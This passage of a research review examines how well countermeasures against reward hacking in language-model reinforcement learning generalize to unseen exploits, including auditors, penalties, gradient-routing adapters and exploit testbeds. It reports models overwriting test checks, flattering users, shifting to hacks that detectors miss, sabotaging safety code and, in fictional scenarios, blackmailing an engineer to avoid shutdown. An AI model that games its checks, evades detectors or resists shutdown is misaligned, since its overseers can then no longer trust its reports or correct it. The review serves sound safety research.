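where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. An answer that looks like an exploit earns close to nothing.

Transfer was tested by training the Auditor on one kind of hacking and measuring its AUC on each kind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

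| Kind of hacking at test | Auditor trained on sycophancy | Auditor trained on length bias | Auditor trained on code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Length bias | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Code gaming | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The Auditor transfers between sycophancy and length bias with very little loss, but it loses most of its skill when transferring to or from code gaming. This fits a plot of the reward model's activations, where sycophantic and padded answers occupy nearly the same region and code gaming forms a separate cluster nearby. But the task and the data change along with the hack, so the table doesn't distinguish the effect of a new exploit from that of a new subject. An Auditor trained only on conversations might also perform poorly on honest code.

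Hacking spread more readily than detection did. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A model that learns to hack in code could therefore also hack in conversation, where an Auditor trained on code would detect little of it.

### Transferred protection against ordinary baselines

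Beigi and colleagues then used each Auditor in the second stage for all three kinds of hacking. The table also includes three existing methods, with scores from the same version of the paper. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's answers drift from those it gave before reinforcement learning. The other two methods change the reward model: ODIN separates its response to length from its response to quality, and InFoRM filters out information irrelevant to the task.

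| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 148 | 4.2 |
| No countermeasure | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| KL penalty | 58.3 | 268 | 48.5 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 195 | 42.1 |
| InFoRM | 47.2 | 208 | 39.8 |
| ARA, trained on sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| ARA, trained on length bias | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| ARA, trained on code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
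| ARA, trained on all three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

ARA outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on the kind of hacking it was trained on. It still does best when transferred between sycophancy and length bias, with 42.1% sycophancy against 47.2% for InFoRM, and 178 tokens against 195 for ODIN.

ARA's advantage disappears when code gaming is either the hack it is trained on or the hack it is tested on. ARA trained on sycophancy leaves code gaming at 48.2%, compared with 48.5% for the plain KL penalty, and ARA trained on length bias does slightly worse than the KL penalty. ARA trained on code gaming beats the KL penalty on sycophancy and length bias but loses to ODIN and InFoRM on both. Beigi and colleagues call these transfers weaker but still meaningful. Their comparison is with no countermeasure, and ARA gains little or nothing over methods that use no information about the specific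 exploit.

It is odd that an Auditor with an AUC of 0.58 cuts code gaming by 13 points. One explanation is that the gate works as a KL penalty in disguise. The second stage also subtracts a KL term with weight $\beta$. Suppose the Auditor can't tell exploits from honest answers and gives every answer the same score $c$. The objective is then

$$c^{\gamma}R-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;=\;c^{\gamma}\Big(R-\frac{\beta}{c^{\gamma}}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

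which is ordinary training with a stronger KL penalty. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=2$, the penalty is four times as strong. This is only a guess about what happened in these runs, but it would account for the near-tie between 48.2% and 48.5%. Running the second stage with the Auditor's scores shuffled among the answers would test it. The transfer results also cover only hacking, so they don't show whether the transferred Auditor kept the models as helpful as ARA does on its own domain.

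Training a single Auditor on all three kinds of hacking gives nearly the same protection as training three specialized ones. This is useful to a developer who already has a list of exploits to worry about, but it isn't evidence about unlisted exploits, because no kind of hacking was left out of training. The closest match to DomainBed would be to train on two kinds and test on the third. The result could well depend on which kind is held out, since length bias would be an easy test after training on sycophancy, while code gaming would be a hard one.

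As far as the paper shows, ARA was also tuned more carefully than its simple rivals. Beigi and colleagues varied the gate's strength from 0 to 8 and chose 2 for sycophancy and length bias and 3 for code gaming. They tried Auditors of 5 to 85 million parameters and found a different best size for each kind of hacking. A later version of the paper adds sweeps over nine more settings. The paper gives only one score per task for the KL penalty, so readers can't tell whether another weight would have done better. The sweeps also compare settings on the same hacking and utility measures as the main results. If the sweeps used no separate validation data, that amounts to oracle selection.

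The later version includes one well-matched baseline, which retrains the reward model on the Hacker's answers and then runs reinforcement learning as usual. It uses the same adversarial examples as ARA but has no gate. On Llama-2-7B, the baseline's rates are 46.8% for sycophancy and 35.8% for code gaming, compared with 39.1% and 21.8% for ARA. The gate therefore seems to help against familiar exploits.

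A general language model, which isn't trained for one particular domain, could also be used to detect exploits. Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how genuine 1,000 high-reward answers were, half of which were exploits. Its ratings averaged 0.78 for genuine answers and 0.34 for exploits, compared with 0.82 and 0.19 for the Auditor. GPT-4 separated the two less well, but it might do better than a sycophancy-trained Auditor at detecting code gaming, where that Auditor performs close to chance.

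### Safety training in chats, tests with tools

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found that Claude models that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code for safety research. Standard safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the models behave well on chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job by itself. The safety training targeted the consequences of hacking, and the agentic tests changed the task format.

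Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the same kind of gap in more detail, though in models that had not been taught to hack. Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In fictional scenarios where the model could act on its own, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their remedies would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, but their experiments show how a fix can fit its test too closely.

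They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios built like the test. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%.

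A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well on the scenario tests as 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. It contained chats in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the near-copies lowered the measured rate without improving held-out audits, and they consider this risky because the original test then no longer detects the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

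The comparison between the two datasets is fairly fair, since both went through several rounds of improvement. The effort put into the data mattered at least as much as the choice of scenario. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and without that step the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Comparing a polished version of one dataset with a rough version of the other could have made either one look better.

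However, Kutasov and colleagues used the scenario tests to choose among many versions of their data, and they describe that iteration as one of the most important parts of the work. The scenario results therefore influenced which advice chats they kept, even though the chats look nothing like the scenarios. This is a mild form of oracle selection, and it makes the 1% less impressive than the result on the broader assessment.

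A change that took less work also helped. The researchers took existing chat environments for safety training, left the users' requests alone, and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, along with more varied instructions. Scores on the scenario tests then improved slightly but significantly faster during training. Like the random colour shifts that helped on the tumour slides, this change varies something irrelevant to the task so that the model's good behaviour doesn't come to depend on it. It also required someone to notice that training and use differed in whether tools were present.

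## Gradient routing when the detector misses some exploits

A developer who penalizes or screens out detected hacks depends on the detector, and real detectors make systematic mistakes. When Wong and colleagues trained models against a language-model judge, more of the hacks came with explanations and printed test results, which the judge tended to accept. Simulated detectors with randomly flipped labels suppressed hacking at least as well, even when they were less accurate, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

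Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, deliberately built detectors that flag some types of hack (the detectable ones) and never flag others (the undetectable ones). The undetectable hacks still earn reward during training, so they are held out from the detector but not from the model, as when a developer overlooks an exploit. Among the countermeasures covered so far, this is the closest published work to a held-out-exploit test.

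### Two adapters, one of them temporary

Training updates a model's weights using gradients, which measure how changing each weight would make an answer more or less likely. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing which weights each piece of training data may change. Ward's team adapted this to reinforcement learning in a method called GRAFT, which freezes the original model and adds two adapters, small sets of new weights, to every layer. In Qwen3-8B, the two adapters together amount to about 0.7% of the model's size. One is meant to hold useful skills and is kept, while the other is meant to hold the hacking and is removed.

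1. The model answers a batch of prompts with both adapters switched on, and the environment rewards the answers as usual.
2. The detector flags some answers as hacks.
3. Flagged answers change only the removable adapter, at double strength. All other answers change both adapters.
4. The model also answers some "anchor" prompts with only the kept adapter switched on, usually in an environment without a loophole. These answers change only the kept adapter, so that it learns to work alone.

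After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter. With $U$ for the unflagged answers, $F$ for the flagged ones, $A$ for the anchor answers and $\ell_i$ for the training loss on answer $i$, the two updates are

$$g_{\text{kept}}\propto\sum_{i\in U\cup A}\nabla_{\text{kept}}\,\ell_i,\qquad g_{\text{removable}}\propto\sum_{i\in U}\nabla_{\text{removable}}\,\ell_i+2\sum_{i\in F}\nabla_{\text{removable}}\,\ell_i.$$

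The factor of 2 compensates for the update that the kept adapter skips. Without it, detected hacks would become common more slowly than undetected ones, and the detector would act as a weak penalty that the model could learn to evade.

An undetected hack belongs to $U$, so it earns full reward and changes both adapters, including the one that is kept. GRAFT also strengthens the hack's effect by leaving flagged answers out of the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 flagged hacks and one correct answer, which all earn 1, and three wrong answers, which earn 0. With the ordinary average of 0.81, the correct answer's advantage is 0.48 and each wrong answer's is −2.08, so the kept adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. With GRAFT's average of 0.25, the advantages are 1.92 and −0.64. But if an undetected hack took the place of the correct answer,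 it would also get 1.92, four times the 0.48 it would get with the ordinary average.

### Absorption

The hope is that the removable adapter will also learn the hacks the detector misses. Cloud's team called this effect absorption. In their explanation, routing some examples to one region of a network creates features there that are also useful for related examples. Those features are active when the network processes the related examples, which reduces its errors on them. Smaller errors mean smaller updates, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. In one demonstration, the team routed the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's internal signals. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became strongly associated with that dimension, though the team had not routed them.

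In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they aimed to delete the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the part they kept. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced its strongest updates in the removable part.

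However, the labels in that experiment were missing at random, so the unlabelled Spanish stories were like the labelled ones, and features learned from one group fit the other. Exploits that the detector misses may have little in common with those it catches, and Shilov and colleagues didn't test that case.

### Three hacks in a number game

Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same fine-tuning on solutions that included a few hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the number game from *Countdown-Code*, where the model can edit the function that checks its answer. Their detector flags every answer that replaces the check with one that always passes, but never flags an answer that deletes the rule about using each number once or swaps in an easier puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the check in 2.0% of its answers, deleted the rule in 1.6% and changed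 the puzzle in 0.8%.

They trained three seeds for each baseline and eight for GRAFT.

| Training | Hacking afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | replaced the check in most answers |
| Penalty for flagged answers | never replaced the check, but deleted the rule in about 26% of answers |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | hacked in about 22% of answers |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | replaced the check in up to 38% of answers |
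| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | hacked in 1.6% of answers |

Regardless of its size, the penalty moved the model from a hack the detector could catch to one it couldn't. GRAFT also kept the model useful. In a version of the game without the loophole, the model's final solve rate was 16 points above the starting model's according to the main text, or 19 according to an appendix table.

The absence of undetectable hacks in the last row is weak evidence that GRAFT's deletion removes them along with detectable ones. The undetectable types never emerged during GRAFT training, even with both adapters switched on.

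The result does show that GRAFT didn't push the model towards undetectable hacks. Under a penalty, deleting the rule earns more reward than replacing the check. Under GRAFT both earn the same, so a model that already succeeds by replacing the check gains nothing by finding another exploit. Ward's team lists this as one possible mechanism and calls it preempting exploration. It probably works only while the detectable hack is easy to find and earns at least as much reward as the others. It would offer no protection on problems where the overlooked exploit was the only one available.

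A test on other tasks provides better evidence for removal. The researchers gave the trained models LeetCode problems in a similar two-file format, where a model can hard-code the expected answers to the visible tests, which is impossible in the number game. The "all hacks" column is the sum of the paper's categories, and the score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Training | Hard-coding (%) | All hacks (%) | Score (%) |
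| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| No countermeasure | 31.2 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Penalty | 28.8 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.0 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 30.8 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 7.6 | 9.9 | 31.3 |
| Hack-free LeetCode problems only | 7.2 | 8.8 | 46.4 |

Here an exploit that the detector had never flagged appeared in the full model, and deleting the adapter brought it back to the starting rate. But the kept adapter had never trained on a task where hard-coding earns reward, so its training gave it little incentive to hard-code. It had also trained on honest LeetCode problems as the anchor, and training on those problems alone gave about the same hack rate and a much higher score. The spillover also depended on prompt wording. In four of five rewordings of the test prompts, the full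 model hacked about as rarely as the starting model, and deleting the adapter only lowered task performance, by 3 to 7 points.

### Six toy tasks where the missed hacks appear

Undetectable hacks appeared throughout training in some of the six small environments that Ward and colleagues built for SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point, and on colour questions each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1. The detector flags the last three words but not "indeed". In every environment, half of the prompts offer no reward for hacking.

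The last column gives the hack rate before training and, in parentheses, the part that the detector misses.

| Task | Detector flags | Detector misses | Hack rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a phrase once | immediate repeats | repeats with words in between | 0.3 (0.2) |
| Add two numbers | "indeed" | only the other three words | 14.7 (2.8) |
| Sort a list | exact copies of the unsorted list | copies with commas or the like | 4.7 (3.3) |
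| Questions about objects | "actually", "exactly", "quite" | only "indeed" | 8.0 (6.4) |
| Questions about cities | "indeed" | only the other three words | 3.7 (1.5) |
| Questions from a boss or student | the flattering word "beautiful" | other flattery, such as "lovely" | 3.0 (2.0) |

Without a countermeasure, the models learned both detectable and undetectable forms of the hack. With a penalty or screening, they used the undetectable forms almost exclusively. On the object questions, the penalized model consistently said "indeed". GRAFT models hacked freely until the researchers deleted the removable adapter, and then the rates of both forms dropped to about zero. These results are averages over three seeds.

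Gradient routing did remove undetected hacking in these tasks, but the missed hacks are close relatives of the detected ones. A model that pads its answers with "actually" needs to learn very little more to pad them with "indeed". In domain generalization terms, this is like testing on a new photograph from a camera used in training. The evidence supports transfer within an exploit family but doesn't cover exploits that use a different flaw.

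Even within a family, results can depend heavily on which forms the detector catches. Ward's team swapped the detectable and undetectable forms in three environments. GRAFT still worked on the cities and on the boss and student questions, which they attribute to the detector still catching a substantial share of the hacks. In the addition task, the swapped detector missed "indeed", and the model hacked in about 60% of its answers after the deletion. They had designed the original environments so that untreated models would settle on a detectable form. A developer can't arrange this, and can't check it either, because undetected hacks aren't counted.

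The team also made the detector miss detectable hacks at random, so that it caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of them. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at all three detection rates, though it often did worse on the task itself. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model copied the list on every prompt. It never produced a sorted list that training could reward, and GRAFT could not correct this. A penalty did slightly better because it lowers the reward for hacking.

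### Hidden hacks in a fixed dataset

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at computer tasks, without reinforcement learning. Half of the attempts contained hacks. They labelled a random fifth of the hacks and left the others mixed with honest attempts. Since the data were fixed, the model couldn't avoid the unlabelled hacks by failing to explore them.

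Ward's team then tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. GRAFT's model never did. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest attempts each cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80%. Routing clearly made a difference, but GRAFT's 0% rate is hard to interpret. The model trained only on honest attempts still cheated when told to, so GRAFT must have done something beyond keeping the hacks out. The team adds that ignoring such a request may not be desirable. Without the prompt, nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the version without routing, which solved more of them. Each result comes from one training run, and the missing labels were again random.

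Absorption remains a hypothesis. The removable adapter might instead protect the kept one through inoculation. If the removable adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, the model's predictions need little correction, so both adapters change less. GRAFT beat a version that trained the removable adapter first and then froze it, so inoculation by a fixed adapter probably isn't the full explanation. But Ward's team calls its evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs on the toy tasks, updates to the two adapters didn't show the strong separation seen in the Spanish experiment.

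### What the researchers tuned, and on what

The study's selection rule is a strength because it avoids oracle selection. For the number game, the researchers tuned learning rates using only the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, both of which a developer could see, so the undetectable hacks played no part in the score. They also show that, among the baselines, this rule favours a penalized model that appears free of hacks but hacks in 28% of its answers. Training-domain validation failed in the same way on Colored MNIST.

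The methods weren't tuned equally, however. GRAFT, the penalty and a method that steers the model's internal signals each had their own learning-rate search, while inoculation prompting used the rate from the untreated run, though the researchers tried several prompts for it and reported the strongest. In a version of the game where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and solving, and all the methods solved about as many puzzles as each other. The number-game experiments also lack two useful comparisons, screening and a loophole-free baseline trained on the true reward.

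In the toy tasks, the researchers chose the penalty's size from three values for each environment and otherwise gave all methods the same settings. GRAFT also used a penalty, applied to flagged hacks in its anchor answers, which made up a fifth of the total and came from the same hackable environment. Without anchors, its task performance fell to near zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. A separate run with hack-free anchors still ended with no hacking, even at 16 ordinary answers per anchor answer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the anchors alone had produced the gains in task performance.

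The choice of environments favours GRAFT more than the tuning does. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which plain training lost accuracy. Ward's team went further and adjusted its toy environments until the penalty, the main alternative to GRAFT, failed on the undetectable hacks. They say they didn't adjust the splits to suit GRAFT, and that they haven't measured how often penalties fail like this in practice. Their reinforcement learning runs use only single-turn tasks, models of up to 8 billion parameters, and simple rules as detectors. A language-model judge, whose blind spots the researchers wouldn't choose, might interact with the routing differently.

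## Which protocol choices removed the gains, and which apply to reward hacking

When researchers changed how they compared domain generalization methods with plain training (ERM), most of the claimed gains shrank or disappeared. They often changed several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which changes mattered. A choice that raises ERM's score may raise the other methods' scores just as much, leaving their gains intact. For example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a larger network helped ERM, but the rival methods used the same network.

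The table therefore gives the effect of each choice on a method's lead over ERM, where reported, and separates measured effects from suspected ones.

| Choice | Effect in the image benchmarks | Evidence | Control in the reward-hacking studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of the baseline | MIRO's lead over ERM fell from 1.7 points to 0.5 once both used the ERM++ recipe | measured | partial: *Steering RL Training* has a loophole-free baseline but an untuned penalty |
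| Equal tuning budget | ordinary tuning of ERM on FMoW erased Fish's lead of 2.3 points | measured on one dataset, suspected in DomainBed | partial: Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for some methods only |
| Selection rule | on the 10% domain of Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by 35 points with test labels and by 0.1 without | measured | yes in Ward's number game, absent or unclear elsewhere |
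| What is held out | Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments, where training covers every group, and no method gained more than 1.8 on the other WILDS datasets | suspected, since the datasets differ in other ways | mostly no: new problems, same exploit |
| Leakage from pretraining | CORAL led ERM by 0.6 points on DomainNet with pretraining and trailed by 2.0 without | suspected, since the two protocols differed | no |
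| Number of test domains | sharing hyperparameters among three test domains cut the oracle's advantage by at most 0.54 points | measured | rarely: usually one to three kinds of exploit |
| Repeats | ERM's DomainBed average moved by 0.4 points between versions, twice CORAL's first lead | measured | three runs in most studies, ten in Wong and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for the baseline, because Teterwak and colleagues added and removed each part of ERM++ separately and then applied the same recipe to MIRO. The largest number in the table is for the selection rule, but it comes from a dataset built to mislead. Oracle selection raised ERM's DomainBed average by 1.9 points.

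Some of the suspicions may never have had much evidence to support them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't isolate the effects of careful tuning or of the extra digits in Rotated MNIST, and Yu's team found a disagreement between rankings that chance could explain.

In the reward-hacking studies, the weakest controls are those that need new environments. Equal tuning, a stated selection rule and more repeats require only computing time. For a held-out exploit family, somebody must design the loopholes, check that they work and check that the model can find them.

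Ward and colleagues show that a fair selection rule is possible. To imitate a developer choosing among finished models, they rank the models by

$$\text{training reward}-2\times\text{rate of flagged hacks}.$$

The factor of 2 is the team's choice, and a different factor could change which model is selected. Their tuning was less even-handed because they adjusted the training settings, apart from the learning rate, until untreated runs were stable and consistent, then used those settings for every method. They don't expect this to change their main results, but a countermeasure can need different settings from an untreated run.

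### What a countermeasure has to beat

ERM was a demanding baseline because a practitioner could reasonably use it. Training without a countermeasure is the closest match to ERM as a procedure, but no developer who knew about a loophole would accept a model like the untreated one in *Steering RL Training*, which hacked in 79% of its answers. Almost any countermeasure improves on that, so the two serious baselines are a simple penalty, tuned as carefully as the new method, and training in an environment without the loophole.

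A penalty needs tuning because it has to be larger when the detector catches fewer hacks, as in the overwritten-tests benchmark. Ward and colleagues ran an experiment in which they made their detector miss more and more hacks. In the task with questions about objects, a model can earn up to 0.3 extra by adding words such as "actually". When the detector catches a tenth of these answers, the penalty has to be at least 0.3/0.1 = 3 to cancel that gain. The researchers fixed it at 2 for this experiment, although they had chosen 10 for the same task when detection was perfect. A hack with three flagged words therefore gained 0.3 and lost 0.2 on average. Part of GRAFT's advantage at low detection rates may come from that untuned penalty, although a larger penalty still wouldn't discourage "indeed", which the detector never flags.

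Training in a loophole-free environment is a realistic alternative to a countermeasure only for familiar exploits, because developers can usually repair flaws they know about. For held-out exploits, which stand in for unknown flaws, it is an upper bound, like the reference models that Teterwak and colleagues trained on every domain, including the test domain. The realistic baseline there is to repair every known loophole, leave the held-out one open and train as usual. The countermeasure studies covered so far don't include that run.

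Ward's team did include a related model, trained only on programming problems without a loophole. They tested all their models on HumanEval in a format that let the models edit the tests.

| Training | Hacked answers (%) | Problems solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 60.5 |
| No countermeasure, number game | 29.2 | 44.6 |
| Penalty, number game | 7.4 | 70.7 |
| GRAFT, number game, removable adapter deleted | 1.2 | 68.9 |
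| Hack-free programming problems only | 0.7 | 75.1 |

Compared with no countermeasure, GRAFT lowers hacking by 28 points and raises the solve rate by 24 points. Compared with hack-free training, it hacks slightly more and its solve rate is 6 points lower. The hack-free model had an advantage because its training problems resemble HumanEval more than the number game does. In the number game, it barely improved on the starting model. Even so, the choice of baseline changes GRAFT's result from a large gain to a small loss. The penalty's solve rate is higher than GRAFT's, but its standard error is 7.8 points over three runs, so the lead is not reliable evidence of a real difference.

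### When the untreated model doesn't hack

If the untreated model never uses an exploit, its hacking rate on that exploit is already zero, so no countermeasure can lower it. This floor effect is most likely on held-out exploits, because a model that has learned one hack may not be able or inclined to use another.

EleutherAI ran into the problem with djinn, its testbed of coding problems with 26 exploit types. Each exploit type has its own flawed checking program that accepts a particular trick, and a secure checker determines whether the answer is correct. The tricks range from inserting a specific string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes the expected answers. Every problem statement contains a hint from which a model could in principle work out the trick, usually disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

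The researchers first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mostly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem, but hacking emerged very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked for it. In one run, the gap between the scores from the flawed and the secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs, which sometimes passed a weak set of tests, rather than from hacking.

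They then switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed example answers. They trained each model for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested it on the other 13. The models used the unseen types at approximately these rates.

| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |

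GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B could find about the same number of the unseen exploits, but only GPT-OSS used them without being asked. So a countermeasure could show a gain of up to 25 points on GPT-OSS but at most 5 on Qwen, where a useless countermeasure would look nearly as good as a perfect one.

A low hack rate also makes a real effect harder to detect. If a countermeasure halves the rate, reliably detecting a drop from 25% to 12.5% takes about 150 answers per model, while a drop from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140. These figures assume the answers are independent, which is optimistic when they all come from one trained model.

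Asking a model to hack raises the hacking rate above the floor, but it also changes what is measured. A model that refuses may have lost the tendency to hack, or it may just have become worse at following instructions. Ward's team had this problem with their largest model.

Low hacking rates are also common outside djinn, for example in most of the *Countdown-Code* models before fine-tuning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers multi-step tasks with tools, where a model can skip a verification step or tamper with the function that evaluates it. Across 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

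Yudelson and Ivanov avoided the floor when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by reinforcement learning in a diverse set of hackable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to hack, and they also hacked in held-out environments with a different structure. Such models would make it possible to measure whether a countermeasure reduces hacking on unseen exploits.

The stage of training also matters. In a later post, EleutherAI followed GPT-OSS 20B through fine-tuning on exploits and measured how often it used ten exploit types at successive checkpoints. The rate was 0.03% at checkpoint 1, 0.45% at checkpoint 15, 6.6% at checkpoint 44 and 61% at checkpoint 228. Four of the more complicated types didn't appear at all before checkpoint 25. A comparison of countermeasures at checkpoint 15 would have ended in a tie near zero, however different the methods were. (The write-up describes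 the ten types as absent from the training data, but also says at one point that training used the test split, so these rates are better evidence about timing than about transfer.)

Researchers could avoid the floor by screening exploits on untreated models before running any countermeasure, as Koh and colleagues screened shifts for WILDS.

### Exploits that the model has read about

Drawings were a poor held-out domain for CLIP because its pretraining data included drawings. A language model's pretraining text can similarly include descriptions of an exploit, since blog posts, papers and code discussions describe how models overwrite tests. Keeping the exploit out of the countermeasure's training then doesn't make it new to the model.

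*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone can change a model's behaviour. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large collections of documents, one describing Claude as an assistant that often reward hacks and the other as one that never does. Both discuss reward hacking, but neither contains an example of a model doing it. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to exaggerate or cut corners.

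| Model | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Hacking roughly doubled after the first collection of text and fell by about a quarter after the second. However, one of the smaller models didn't hack more after the first collection, another didn't hack less after the second, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary. The collections were also large (150 million and 92 million tokens) and far more concentrated than anything in ordinary web text.

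The more serious exploit, overwriting a test function, again shows a floor effect. After light training on answer format, Haiku attempted it in 0.02% of cases without any documents and in 0.09% after the pro-hacking documents. More realistic later training reduced the rate to zero or within error of zero, although small increases in milder kinds of hacking remained.

Later reinforcement learning can bring back an influence that earlier training had suppressed. Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents, then on ordinary helpful conversations until they showed very little reward-seeking, and finally in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All the models then hacked more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents also sought reward at substantially higher rates, a difference that a test before reinforcement learning would have missed.

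EleutherAI has since built a model to study this in djinn. *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, from August 2026, is Qwen3-8B trained on about 70,000 documents on reward hacking from the UK's AI Security Institute, plus 2,973 documents describing djinn's own exploits. When asked to hack and given a description of the flawed checker, it exploited the checker in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for ordinary Qwen3-8B. Its hacks were concentrated in the same three exploit types that the ordinary model favours. The other exploits in the documents hardly appeared, so training on them seems to have amplified hacks the model already tended towards without teaching it new kinds.

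The training also cut the share of problems the model solved honestly from 15.3% to 7.9%, so the trained model can't be compared cleanly with the original. During reinforcement learning on problem sets with many of the three favoured types, the model hacked almost everywhere within tens of steps, but it didn't do so on sets with few of them. EleutherAI's description doesn't include the same runs on ordinary Qwen3-8B for comparison, so the documents may not have started the hacking.

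Examples of hacking in the fine-tuning data are a more direct kind of leak. *Countdown-Code* varied the share of cheating solutions in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%. With 10% or 20% cheats, both reached 45–52%. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% in every case, but got there sooner with more cheats. Two studies of the same countermeasure could therefore report very different untreated hack rates if their fine-tuning data contained different amounts of cheating.

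The studies covered so far generally start every method from the same model, which removes this difference within a study but doesn't show whether a held-out exploit was new to the model. EleutherAI also asks the untreated model to hack, which is a useful control because an exploit the model can already carry out on request isn't new to it, even if the detector has never seen it.

### How exploits differ from hospitals

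The slides from the fifth hospital in WILDS are the same whichever method a researcher trains. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own training answers, so a countermeasure changes which exploits the model tries. In the number game that Ward's team used, the untreated model mostly replaced the checking function, while the penalized model deleted a rule from that function in about 26% of its answers.

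This complicates the screening of exploits, because an untreated model that has found one easy hack has little incentive to look for others. Screening would have discarded rule deletion as rarely used, yet the penalty failed on that exploit. Researchers would need to measure how often the untreated model uses each exploit when all the other loopholes are closed. A countermeasure can't show a gain on an exploit that the untreated model never uses, but it can still make the model use that exploit more.

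A model may start hacking without intending to cheat. In its checkpoint study, EleutherAI looked for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning that preceded successful hacks. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 hacks (62.5%) contained none of these words. At checkpoint 44, this was true of only 32 of 192 (17%). Early hacks seem to be accidents that turn out to work. The model was learning from fixed examples, so hacking in reinforcement learning may develop differently. If it develops in the same way, a detector trained to recognize deliberate cheating would miss the early hacks that lead to later ones.

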